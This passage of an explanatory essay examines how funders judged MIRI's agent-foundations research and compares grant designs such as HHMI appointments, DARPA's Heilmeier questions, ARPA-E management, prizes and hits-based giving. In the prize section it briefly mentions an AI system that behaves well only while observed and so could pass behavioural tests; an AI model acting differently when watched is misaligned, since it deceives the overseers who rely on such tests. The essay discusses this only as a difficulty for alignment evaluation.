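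These predictions affect how much a bad review should count. Suppose that outside reviewers would praise a paper like this 8% of the time if it is valuable and 1% of the time if it is worthless. A funder who starts with a 50% chance that the paper is valuable should lower it only to 48% after an unfavourable review, but raise it to 89% after a favourable one. However, a group doing worthless work could also have correctly predicted bad reviews, so the predictions show that Soares understood his critics but not that they were wrong.

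Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had objected in advance to judging the work by its difficulty. He thought that progress at this stage mostly means conceptual clarity, and that the ideas that eventually make AI safe will probably be so simple that a reviewer thinks "I could have thought of that." He saw complicated proofs as a sign that MIRI was still floundering. This fits the deconfusion argument, which implies that the difficulty of deriving a result is a poor measure of progress. But a field that discounts difficulty needs some other test, and outsiders can't easily check whether someone has become less confused.

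MIRI's best evidence was that two of the papers led to logical induction. One described a way to give mathematical claims probabilities that respected the logical relations between them. The other, on delayed answers, described a way to learn from statistical patterns, such as the frequency of each digit in π. The simplest methods for the two tasks were incompatible, and attempts to combine them produced logical induction. MIRI therefore had more confidence in the earlier papers than the reviewers did, though it accepted most of the criticism as reasonable (MIRI 2016).

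Soares traced most of the disagreement to two other questions. He agreed with the advisers that, by default, people would probably lack a principled understanding of how the first smarter-than-human AI systems reasoned. But he thought that making those systems safe without that understanding would be much harder than the advisers believed, and that basic research could more easily change what kind of AI came first.

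### Dewey's estimate and the portfolio argument

In 2017 Dewey published a personal assessment of the agenda. He agreed with MIRI that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying, and that people should worry about any advanced AI whose behaviour they couldn't explain. He thought a mature version of the agenda had about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if researchers did relatively little other alignment work, and about a 10% chance once he accounted for that other work.

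Dewey had found no case of anyone using a complete theory of ideal reasoning to fix or improve a real AI system, and few AI researchers admired the agenda. He also saw a more promising alternative, in which AI systems learn to reason from human examples and feedback. One reader objected that this alternative might look better only because fewer people had tried to find fault with it. Dewey respected the judgement of MIRI's researchers, however, and took seriously that they were much more optimistic than he was.

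A 10% chance that an agenda is useful can still justify a grant if nobody else is funding it. Under Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic returns, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to the chance that the agenda is useful, divided by the total spent on it so far. Suppose a popular agenda has a 40% chance and has received $50 million, while a neglected one has a 10% chance and has received $2 million. An extra dollar does about six times as much good if it goes to the neglected agenda (0.1/2 compared with 0.4/50). That advantage disappears once spending on the neglected agenda reaches $12.5 million.

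This portfolio argument supports some funding for the neglected agenda, but not unlimited growth. It also depends on the 10% estimate. Many ideas are neglected because they are bad, and if the chance were 1%, the neglected agenda would be the worse choice. Dewey wanted enough work to continue that people would find out if the agenda was more important than it looked. He thought MIRI was already about the right size for that, and was ambivalent about funding its growth.

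### The larger grant

Later that year Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year. This was two and a half times the earlier rate and close to the figure Open Philanthropy had turned down in 2016.

The main new evidence was a very positive review of logical induction by an outstanding machine-learning researcher interested in AI safety. The foundation had never found anyone so well qualified who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's research. It considered the review significant but said it would not generally make such a grant to a laboratory on that basis alone. It was still sceptical after considering its advisers' opinions as a whole.

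Praise from one expert is also weaker evidence if the funder asked many experts, just as one impressive result is weaker evidence if a team ran many experiments. With the probabilities in the earlier example, a single reader is eight times as likely to praise valuable work as worthless work. If 20 readers judge the work independently, praise from at least one of them is only about 4.5 times as likely for valuable work as for worthless work.

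The other reason for the increase was that the foundation had made several more grants in AI safety by 2017, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement. This reason was unrelated to the quality of the research.

### What became of the research

In the same year MIRI moved its main effort to new projects, most of which it did not publish. It hoped to find a practical basis for AI that did not depend on gradient descent, the method by which neural networks learn. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that this work had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. He didn't know whether the cause was their execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. They were also moving too slowly, given how soon they thought very capable AI might arrive.

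That verdict applies to the projects begun in 2017, not the agenda Open Philanthropy had reviewed. Some MIRI researchers continued the older work. In 2020 they published a new way of describing the boundary between an agent and its surroundings, and a theory of reasoning for cases where none of the reasoner's hypotheses is true.

In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities. Its leaders thought alignment research very unlikely to succeed in time, and wanted governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. According to MIRI (2024), the agent foundations team left in June 2024 to continue its work independently. Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had eliminated it and that he had been out of a job for over a month. A reader of *MIRI's June 2024 newsletter* (2024) asked why an organisation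 that wanted a pause would not sponsor the research the pause was meant to allow time for.

MIRI now works mainly on public communication and governance. *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) reports six new papers from MIRI's technical governance team, whose *MIRI TGT Blog* covers subjects such as how to verify what people use computing power for.

### What hindsight can settle

Ten years of the reviewers' 20-year period have passed, and deep learning underlies all the leading AI systems. The reviewers expected the agenda to be least useful in a situation that now looks much more likely than it did in 2016. The case for precise specification has weakened most, because it depended on somebody building advanced AI from a theory, and MIRI's leaders lost hope in their own attempt to find a different basis for advanced AI.

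Soares and the advisers both expected the first very capable systems to arrive without a principled theory of how they reason, but they disagreed about how dangerous that would be. This deeper disagreement is still open because nobody has yet shown that training on human examples and feedback will keep systems safe when they are far more capable than people. If it doesn't, MIRI could prove right that people needed a theory, even though its own research did not supply one in time.

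The outcome is weaker evidence about whether funding MIRI was a good decision. A funder would be disappointed by 90% of agendas with a 10% chance of being useful and by 99% of those with a 1% chance, so a single disappointment hardly distinguishes the two. Supporters of hits-based giving, which accepts many failures for the sake of a few large successes, would not count the decision as a mistake.

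Some criticisms of Open Philanthropy's decisions don't depend on hindsight. In 2016, no outside reviewer assessed the result that MIRI considered its strongest, and the outside reviewers never judged whether the work would reduce risk. The foundation renewed its support in 2017, before the planned reassessment. It had said it would want a case for the work's relevance that was easier to check, and praise for one theorem did not clearly provide that. Both large grants also funded an organisation whose direction could change. By the time the second began, MIRI's main effort was research that the reviewers had not seen and that outsiders mostly could not read. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $4.38 million in 2020, the year MIRI's leaders gave up on that research.

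## How funders select and manage speculative research

Open Philanthropy found experts who could say whether MIRI's theorems were new and difficult, but its advisers could only guess whether anyone would use them to make AI safer. Other funders of speculative research have the same problem and have designed their grants to deal with it in different ways. An agency that pays for projects has to recognise a promising plan, while a foundation that supports people for many years has to recognise a promising researcher. An agency can also hire a programme manager to choose a problem and pay teams to solve it, which works only if the manager can state the problem. A funder that offers a prize needs only a test for the finished result.

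### Judging the plan

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked the two that extended his earlier work. The third was to alter a chosen gene in mammalian cells, and they thought the new DNA would almost never reach its matching place. The NIH approved the grant but advised him to drop the third project. He instead put nearly all his effort into it, and within four years he had strong evidence that it worked. The reviewers of his next application wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." In 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

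*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) uses Capecchi's story to show what a cautious panel can miss. Capecchi said that his funding would have ended if the gamble had failed. Scientists who ignored such advice and failed are rarely written about, so his case doesn't show that the advice was usually bad.

For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran a grant competition at a leading research university and randomly assigned reviewers to proposals, producing 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise. The random assignment rules out the explanation that the strictest reviewers got the most novel proposals. But novel projects may fail more often, so the scores alone can't show whether reviewers marked them down too much.

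Averaging reviewers' scores can add to the problem. Suppose three reviewers score two proposals on a five-point scale. Proposal A gets three 4s and proposal B gets 5, 5 and 1, so A wins by 4 to 3.7. A reviewer who thinks B could be worth a hundred times as much as an ordinary project cannot express this, because the scale stops at 5.

It is unclear how well peer-review scores predict even ordinary success. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) reviews several studies of NIH grants. In one, grants with better scores led to more publications and citations, but a reanalysis of the same data by other researchers found that this held only for the very best scores. At one NIH institute, scores were unrelated to output after adjusting for grant size.

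### Why exploration needs tolerance for early failure

The economist Gustavo Manso worked out what kind of contract would lead someone to try a new method. His main result is that the funder should tolerate failure early and reward success later.

Suppose a researcher has two periods to work in and, like the slot-machine player, chooses between a familiar method that succeeds 60% of the time and a new one that is equally likely to have a success rate of 90% or 10%. If the researcher tries the new method first and it works, the chance that it will work again is 82%. If it fails, the researcher goes back to the familiar method. The table gives the average number of rewarded successes.

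| What the funder rewards | Familiar method twice | New method first |
|---|---|---|
| Every success | 1.20 | 1.21 |
| Every success, but the grant ends after an early failure | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Only a success in the second period | 0.60 | 0.71 |

A funder who cancels grants after an early failure makes the familiar method the better choice for the researcher, even though the new one is slightly better for science. If the funder instead rewards only later success, the new method is clearly better for the researcher too.

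Tolerance alone isn't enough, because a researcher on a guaranteed salary could do nothing. If the funder adds a reward for later success, someone who is idle in the first period still has a 60% chance of earning it. Trying the new method raises that chance by 11 percentage points. With a $100,000 reward, trying the new method is therefore worth only $11,000 more on average than idling, so the funder may need to offer a larger reward. Manso also finds that prompt feedback helps, because it stops people from wasting time on bad ideas.

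The funder has to promise in advance not to cancel the grant. After an early failure, it may well prefer to give the money to someone else, but researchers who expect that will choose safer work from the start.

### Long grants to people

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American research charity, funds biologists on terms close to Manso's contract. It supports them for about five years at a time, lets them change direction, and gives them two years of reduced funding if it doesn't renew their support. At renewal they submit only their five best papers. A standard NIH grant, by contrast, pays for a specific project, usually for three to five years.

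HHMI seems to be lenient at first. It ended 15.5% of appointments at the first review and 28% of the remaining ones at the second. Scientists who had published more were no more likely to pass the first review, but they were more likely to pass the second.

Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes, who still depended mostly on outside grants such as the NIH's. They excluded people with no good match in the other group, which left 69 HHMI scientists and 348 prize winners. They gave more weight to the prize winners whose earlier records were most like those of HHMI appointees, then compared how each group's output changed.

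By this method, an HHMI appointment increased the number of papers a scientist published by 39% and the number among the most-cited 1% in the life sciences by 97%. A scientist who would otherwise have published 100 papers, 12 of them in the top 1%, would publish 139 with the appointment, about 24 of them in the top 1%. The two groups' output stayed close for the first three years and separated only after four or five, so a funder that judged the scheme after one NIH grant cycle would have seen no benefit.

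HHMI's scientists also published about 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before, which Azoulay and colleagues take as evidence that the scientists were taking more risks. But comparable estimates show that their total number of papers rose by about 25%, which would account for most of the increase, so this is weaker evidence than the 35% figure suggests. The HHMI scientists' work did use newer keywords than the prize winners' work, and those keywords overlapped less with the ones in their own earlier papers.

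The larger doubt arises because HHMI did not choose scientists at random, and its appointees already had more than twice as many papers in the top 1%. The weighting corrects for differences that appear in the records, but HHMI's panel may have recognised people who were about to do something new anyway. The HHMI scientists also had more money than those with NIH funding, and published no more papers per dollar. Azoulay and colleagues, one of whom was testing his own theory, could not separate the effects of time, freedom, feedback and money, and they caution that the scheme might not work for less exceptional scientists.

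Grant length by itself may matter less than these results suggest. Suppose a risky project has a 20% chance of success each year, while a safe one has a 90% chance of producing something publishable before the grant ends. With a three-year grant, the risky project has a 49% chance of success, 41 percentage points lower than the safe one. With a five-year grant, its chance rises to 67%, which is still 23 points lower.

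In *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), Kyle Myers and Wei Yang Tham surveyed American academics about hypothetical grants. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks but had no such effect on people without tenure, who presumably still worried about their jobs. The effects were small, and respondents would give up very little money for extra time. *Designing Scientific Grants* (2025), by Christoph Carnehl, Marco Ottaviani and Justus Preusser, uses contract theory to analyse incentive problems at each stage of a grant. On that approach, a longer grant gives researchers more time to recover from a failure but also more time to coast.

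### The Heilmeier questions

DARPA, the US military's agency for high-risk research, hires scientists and engineers for a few years and lets them design programmes and choose whom to fund. George Heilmeier, its director from 1975 to 1977, wrote a set of questions for anyone proposing a programme. DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* lists eight, which come to this:

1. What are you trying to do, in plain language?
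2. How do people do it now, and what limits them?
3. What is new about your approach, and why should it work?
4. Who will benefit, and how much?
5. What are the risks?
6. What will it cost?
7. How long will it take?
8. What tests halfway through and at the end will show whether it has succeeded?

A battery programme at ARPA-E, an agency that applies DARPA's methods to energy, shows how well those methods can work. In 2010 the programme asked for electric-car batteries that stored more than 200 watt-hours per kilogram and cost no more than $250 per kilowatt-hour, when lithium-ion systems typically cost $800 to $1,200. It had $35 million and funded ten teams. Nobody knew which chemistry would succeed, but the final test and the benefit to drivers were both clear.

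Suppose someone in 2014 had proposed to study how an agent should choose when exact copies of it face the same choice. They could have described the puzzle and estimated the cost of three years of work. They would have struggled with the third question because they had no approach yet, and with the fourth because the use of an answer depended on what the answer was. The eighth, how to measure progress, would have been the hardest. They could have promised four papers, but finishing the papers would not have shown that they understood the puzzle any better.

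An applicant who doesn't know what the decisive step will be can still offer the funder a way to check what they have learned. For example, after 18 months they could say which of three approaches they have dropped and give reasons that would persuade a sceptic. This wouldn't show that any of the three would have been useful.

In The Learning Agency's *Does The Heilmeier Catechism Need A 2.0?*, several former programme managers discuss changes to the catechism. Joshua Elliott, who worked at DARPA, sees its questions as a way to make people think and revise, and doesn't expect them to suit every problem. Christian Macedonia, also formerly of DARPA, would let applicants explain why their programme doesn't fit the questions. This would help some exploratory work, but applicants with vague plans could also take advantage of it. A funder could limit this problem by setting aside a fixed share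 of its budget for such exemptions.

Most of ARPA-E's calls for proposals address a problem that one programme director has chosen. According to Executive Gov, the agency also holds an open call every three years for anything that fits its mission, partly to find areas its staff didn't know existed.

Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues think the DARPA model best suits mission-oriented research on "nascent S-curves", meaning technologies that are still improving slowly but may be about to improve quickly. On that account, a programme manager is not much use to a field until it has at least a candidate technology, which agent foundations did not have in 2014.

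### What ARPA-E's records show

ARPA-E asks outside experts to score every full proposal, but its programme directors don't have to follow the scores. This let Goldstein and Kearney compare the projects the directors chose between 2009 and 2015 with the ones they would have chosen by score alone. About half of the funded projects had low scores. Directors were more likely to choose a proposal when the reviewers disagreed about it, particularly if at least one reviewer championed it. They also seemed to favour proposals that reviewers called "creative".

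The low-scoring projects that the directors funded did as well as the others, but no better, on short-term measures such as publications and patents. They should have done worse if the reviewers' scores were a good guide to such output and the directors added nothing. The directors were looking for ideas that might transform energy technology, and a few years of papers and patents aren't enough to tell whether they found any. No one can know what the high-scoring proposals they turned down would have produced.

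Directors also keep changing projects after they start. *Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020), an earlier study of ARPA-E's internal data, found that staff often changed budgets and especially timelines, and reacted more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that they shortened or cut produced less in the short term than projects that ended up a similar size without a cut. This could be because staff were good at spotting failures, or because the cuts disrupted projects that were going well enough. To separate these explanations, an agency would have to randomly spare some projects it would otherwise cut and track their results.

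The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) favoured the directors' freedom and their active management of projects. It drew on analysis that Goldstein and Kearney did as consultants, so it isn't independent confirmation of their findings. Its data covered only the agency's first six years.

ARPA-E's readiness to cut projects can be reconciled with Manso's advice that funders promise not to, because its teams have less freedom to change how much risk they take. An HHMI scientist, who chooses that risk, can respond to the threat of an early review by switching to something safe. A team that has signed up to build one particular kind of battery can't easily do that, so ARPA-E can stop the project early without discouraging exploration nearly as much. The threat may still affect which teams apply, and it gives teams a reason to set themselves easy milestones.

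ARPA-E reviews milestones every quarter. This would do more harm to research that makes little progress for a long time and then succeeds, as protein contact prediction did, than to research that progresses steadily.

### Prizes for results

In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to find longitude at sea. To win the full sum, a method had to be accurate to within half a degree on a voyage to the West Indies, and Parliament left the choice of method open. Many astronomers expected the answer to come from the position of the moon. John Harrison, a clockmaker, solved the problem with a very accurate watch.

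Of these arrangements, only a prize lets a funder pay for the decisive step without knowing what it is or who will find it. The competitors bear the costs of the work, and the funder pays nothing if everyone fails. A team with a 5% chance of winning a $10 million prize has expected winnings of $500,000, so it has no financial reason to enter if the work costs $1 million. Whatever its chances, it also needs to find the money in advance. Harrison worked for decades on the longitude prize and relied partly on advances from the board that ran it, so the prize was in effect also a grant.

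A funder offering a prize also needs a reliable way to test whether an entry has succeeded. Even with a clear standard, the Board of Longitude argued for years over whether Harrison's watch had met it on a voyage to the West Indies. Nobody has an equivalent test for AI alignment, since a system that behaves well only under observation could pass a behavioural test. Prizes should work better for narrower problems that can be stated precisely, such as a mathematical conjecture, but somebody has to find those problems first.

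### Hits-based giving

All of these arrangements will produce many failures if the research is speculative enough. Hits-based giving is a way of deciding whether the failures are worth it. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has used this approach since at least 2016, when it said that if the expected value was high enough, it would support work that was more than 90% likely to fail.

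Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* compares two grants of $1 million. One will certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. The expected value of the second is

0.1 × 5,000 + 0.9 × 0 = 500 deaths prevented,

so the foundation would consider the two equally promising. Its examples of actual hits include a lab that it began to support in 2017, when the lab's leader, David Baker, was struggling to find steady funding for the use of machine learning in protein design. He won a Nobel Prize in 2024. It also lists disappointments, such as pandemic policy work that failed to secure most of the public money it sought.

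A funder can make many such grants without learning whether it chooses them well. Suppose that one funder's risky grants have the 10% chance of success in the example, and another's have only 5%. On average, the second funder saves half as many lives per dollar as it would by always making the safe grant. After ten grants, the first funder has a 35% chance of having had no successes, and the second has a 60% chance. Someone who starts out 50% confident that a funder is the better one should be 37% confident after ten failures, and only 55% confident if one of the ten grants succeeds. Speculative research may also take 20 years to show a result, and by then different people will be making the grants.

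Past successes don't settle the question, for the same reason that tracing breakthroughs backwards doesn't. Open Philanthropy's 2016 essay cited the Green Revolution in farming and the contraceptive pill, which both owed a lot to philanthropists, but acknowledged possible survivorship bias. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Peter Hurford proposed a better test, which was to add up the good done by the greatest successes of the ten biggest foundations from 1975 to 2000 and divide it by everything those foundations had spent. Hurford offered $1,500 for an answer and found a volunteer, but the project ended in August 2017 because most foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and the records that did exist usually started after 2000.

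Coefficient Giving has its staff forecast how grants will turn out and later checks the forecasts. This gives useful feedback, but the early feedback is mostly about near-term events. A grantmaker who is very good at predicting whether a team will hire three people by June may still be poor at predicting whether its theory will matter in 2045.

The foundation also says it doesn't fund a project if it isn't sure what success would look like. This sensibly guards against funding whatever sounds exciting, but it rules out some of the same exploratory work as Heilmeier's eighth question does.

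Foundations often compare hits-based giving to venture capital, where a few enormous successes make up for many failures. A comment on *High-risk high-reward philanthropy*, a post about this comparison, objects that shareholders in a failed company generally lose no more than they put in, while a failed grant can do damage. It might pay for a dangerous experiment or intensify a race between AI companies. If the risky grant above also had a 5% chance of causing 2,000 deaths, its expected value would fall from 500 to 400, and the safe grant would be better. Coefficient Giving considers the worst plausible case before making a grant, but the harm from speculative research can be as hard to foresee as the benefit.

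### Fundamental or intervention research

Longtermists, who give great weight to effects on the distant future, disagree about whether the next dollar should go to *fundamental research* or *intervention research*, given what others already fund. Fundamental research addresses questions such as which risks are largest and when advanced AI will arrive. Intervention research evaluates particular actions, such as passing a certain law.

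Some funders apply Steinhardt's advice to reduce uncertainty as fast as possible. On this view, fundamental research should usually get somewhat more money, because a discovery about which risks matter can make a whole set of intervention studies irrelevant.

The value of fundamental research depends on how much it would reveal and how many people would use it. Suppose a funder must choose which of two risks to work on. An intervention study costs $1 million and is useful only if it addresses the larger risk, so a funder that picks a risk at random spends an average of $2 million for each useful study. A fundamental study that costs $200,000 would pay for itself only if it raised the chance of picking the larger risk from 50% to more than 60%. If ten intervention studies will rely on it, it only has to raise that chance above 51%.

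The case for fundamental research is strongest when a lot of money is about to go into interventions whose assumptions nobody has checked. It is weak if the answer will persuade no one, or if the deadline is too close for anyone to use it. Intervention research also tests assumptions. Someone trying to draft a workable law may discover that the risk it addresses is much smaller than people thought, or too poorly defined to legislate about.

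### How current funders of alignment research divide their calls

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, which pays for research by outside groups. It launched on 30 July 2025 with a little over £15 million (UK AISI, *Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and the first grants had gone to 60 projects in eight countries (UK government, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). That is about £450,000 per project, and the maximum is £1 million. The government also announced a second round.

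UK AISI publishes a research agenda for each field it wants to draw on. One of these, *Learning Theory*, divides the questions in each area into "established subproblems", most of which come with references to earlier work, and new questions on which AISI knows of no prior work. The first three areas (training dynamics, generalisation, and the oversight of systems that people can't easily judge) contain 15 established subproblems and 11 new questions. One established subproblem is to explain why some batch sizes and learning rates work better than others. One new question is how fast a model forgets its safety constraints during further training, and whether anyone can prove a limit on this.

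This is a reasonable way to invite work on routes that don't exist yet, because the funder only has to supply the question. The new questions still call for targeted research, since AISI chose them by reasoning back from ways alignment might fail. They go some way towards the kind of theory MIRI wanted. One is how to describe an ideal learner mathematically, but with calculations fast enough for guarantees to apply to real systems. The approach is less suited to researchers whose main contribution would be finding a better question.

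Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page by MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers. Early that year the foundation, still under its old name, issued *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which listed research areas it had chosen with its technical advisers. It expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months, on anything from computing credits for one experiment to the start-up costs of a new organisation. If it spent about that much, most of the team's grant money that year was awarded in other ways. The team also does "active grantmaking", in which staff identify missing work and look for someone to do it.

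The foundation has separate calls for other purposes. One, with a deadline in January 2026, was for AI governance. Another funds capacity building, such as career advice, media and shared workspaces for people who work on AI risk. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Open call*, its grants average about $300,000 and often last several years. Because field building has its own budget, it is harder to justify a weak research project on the grounds that the project trains people.
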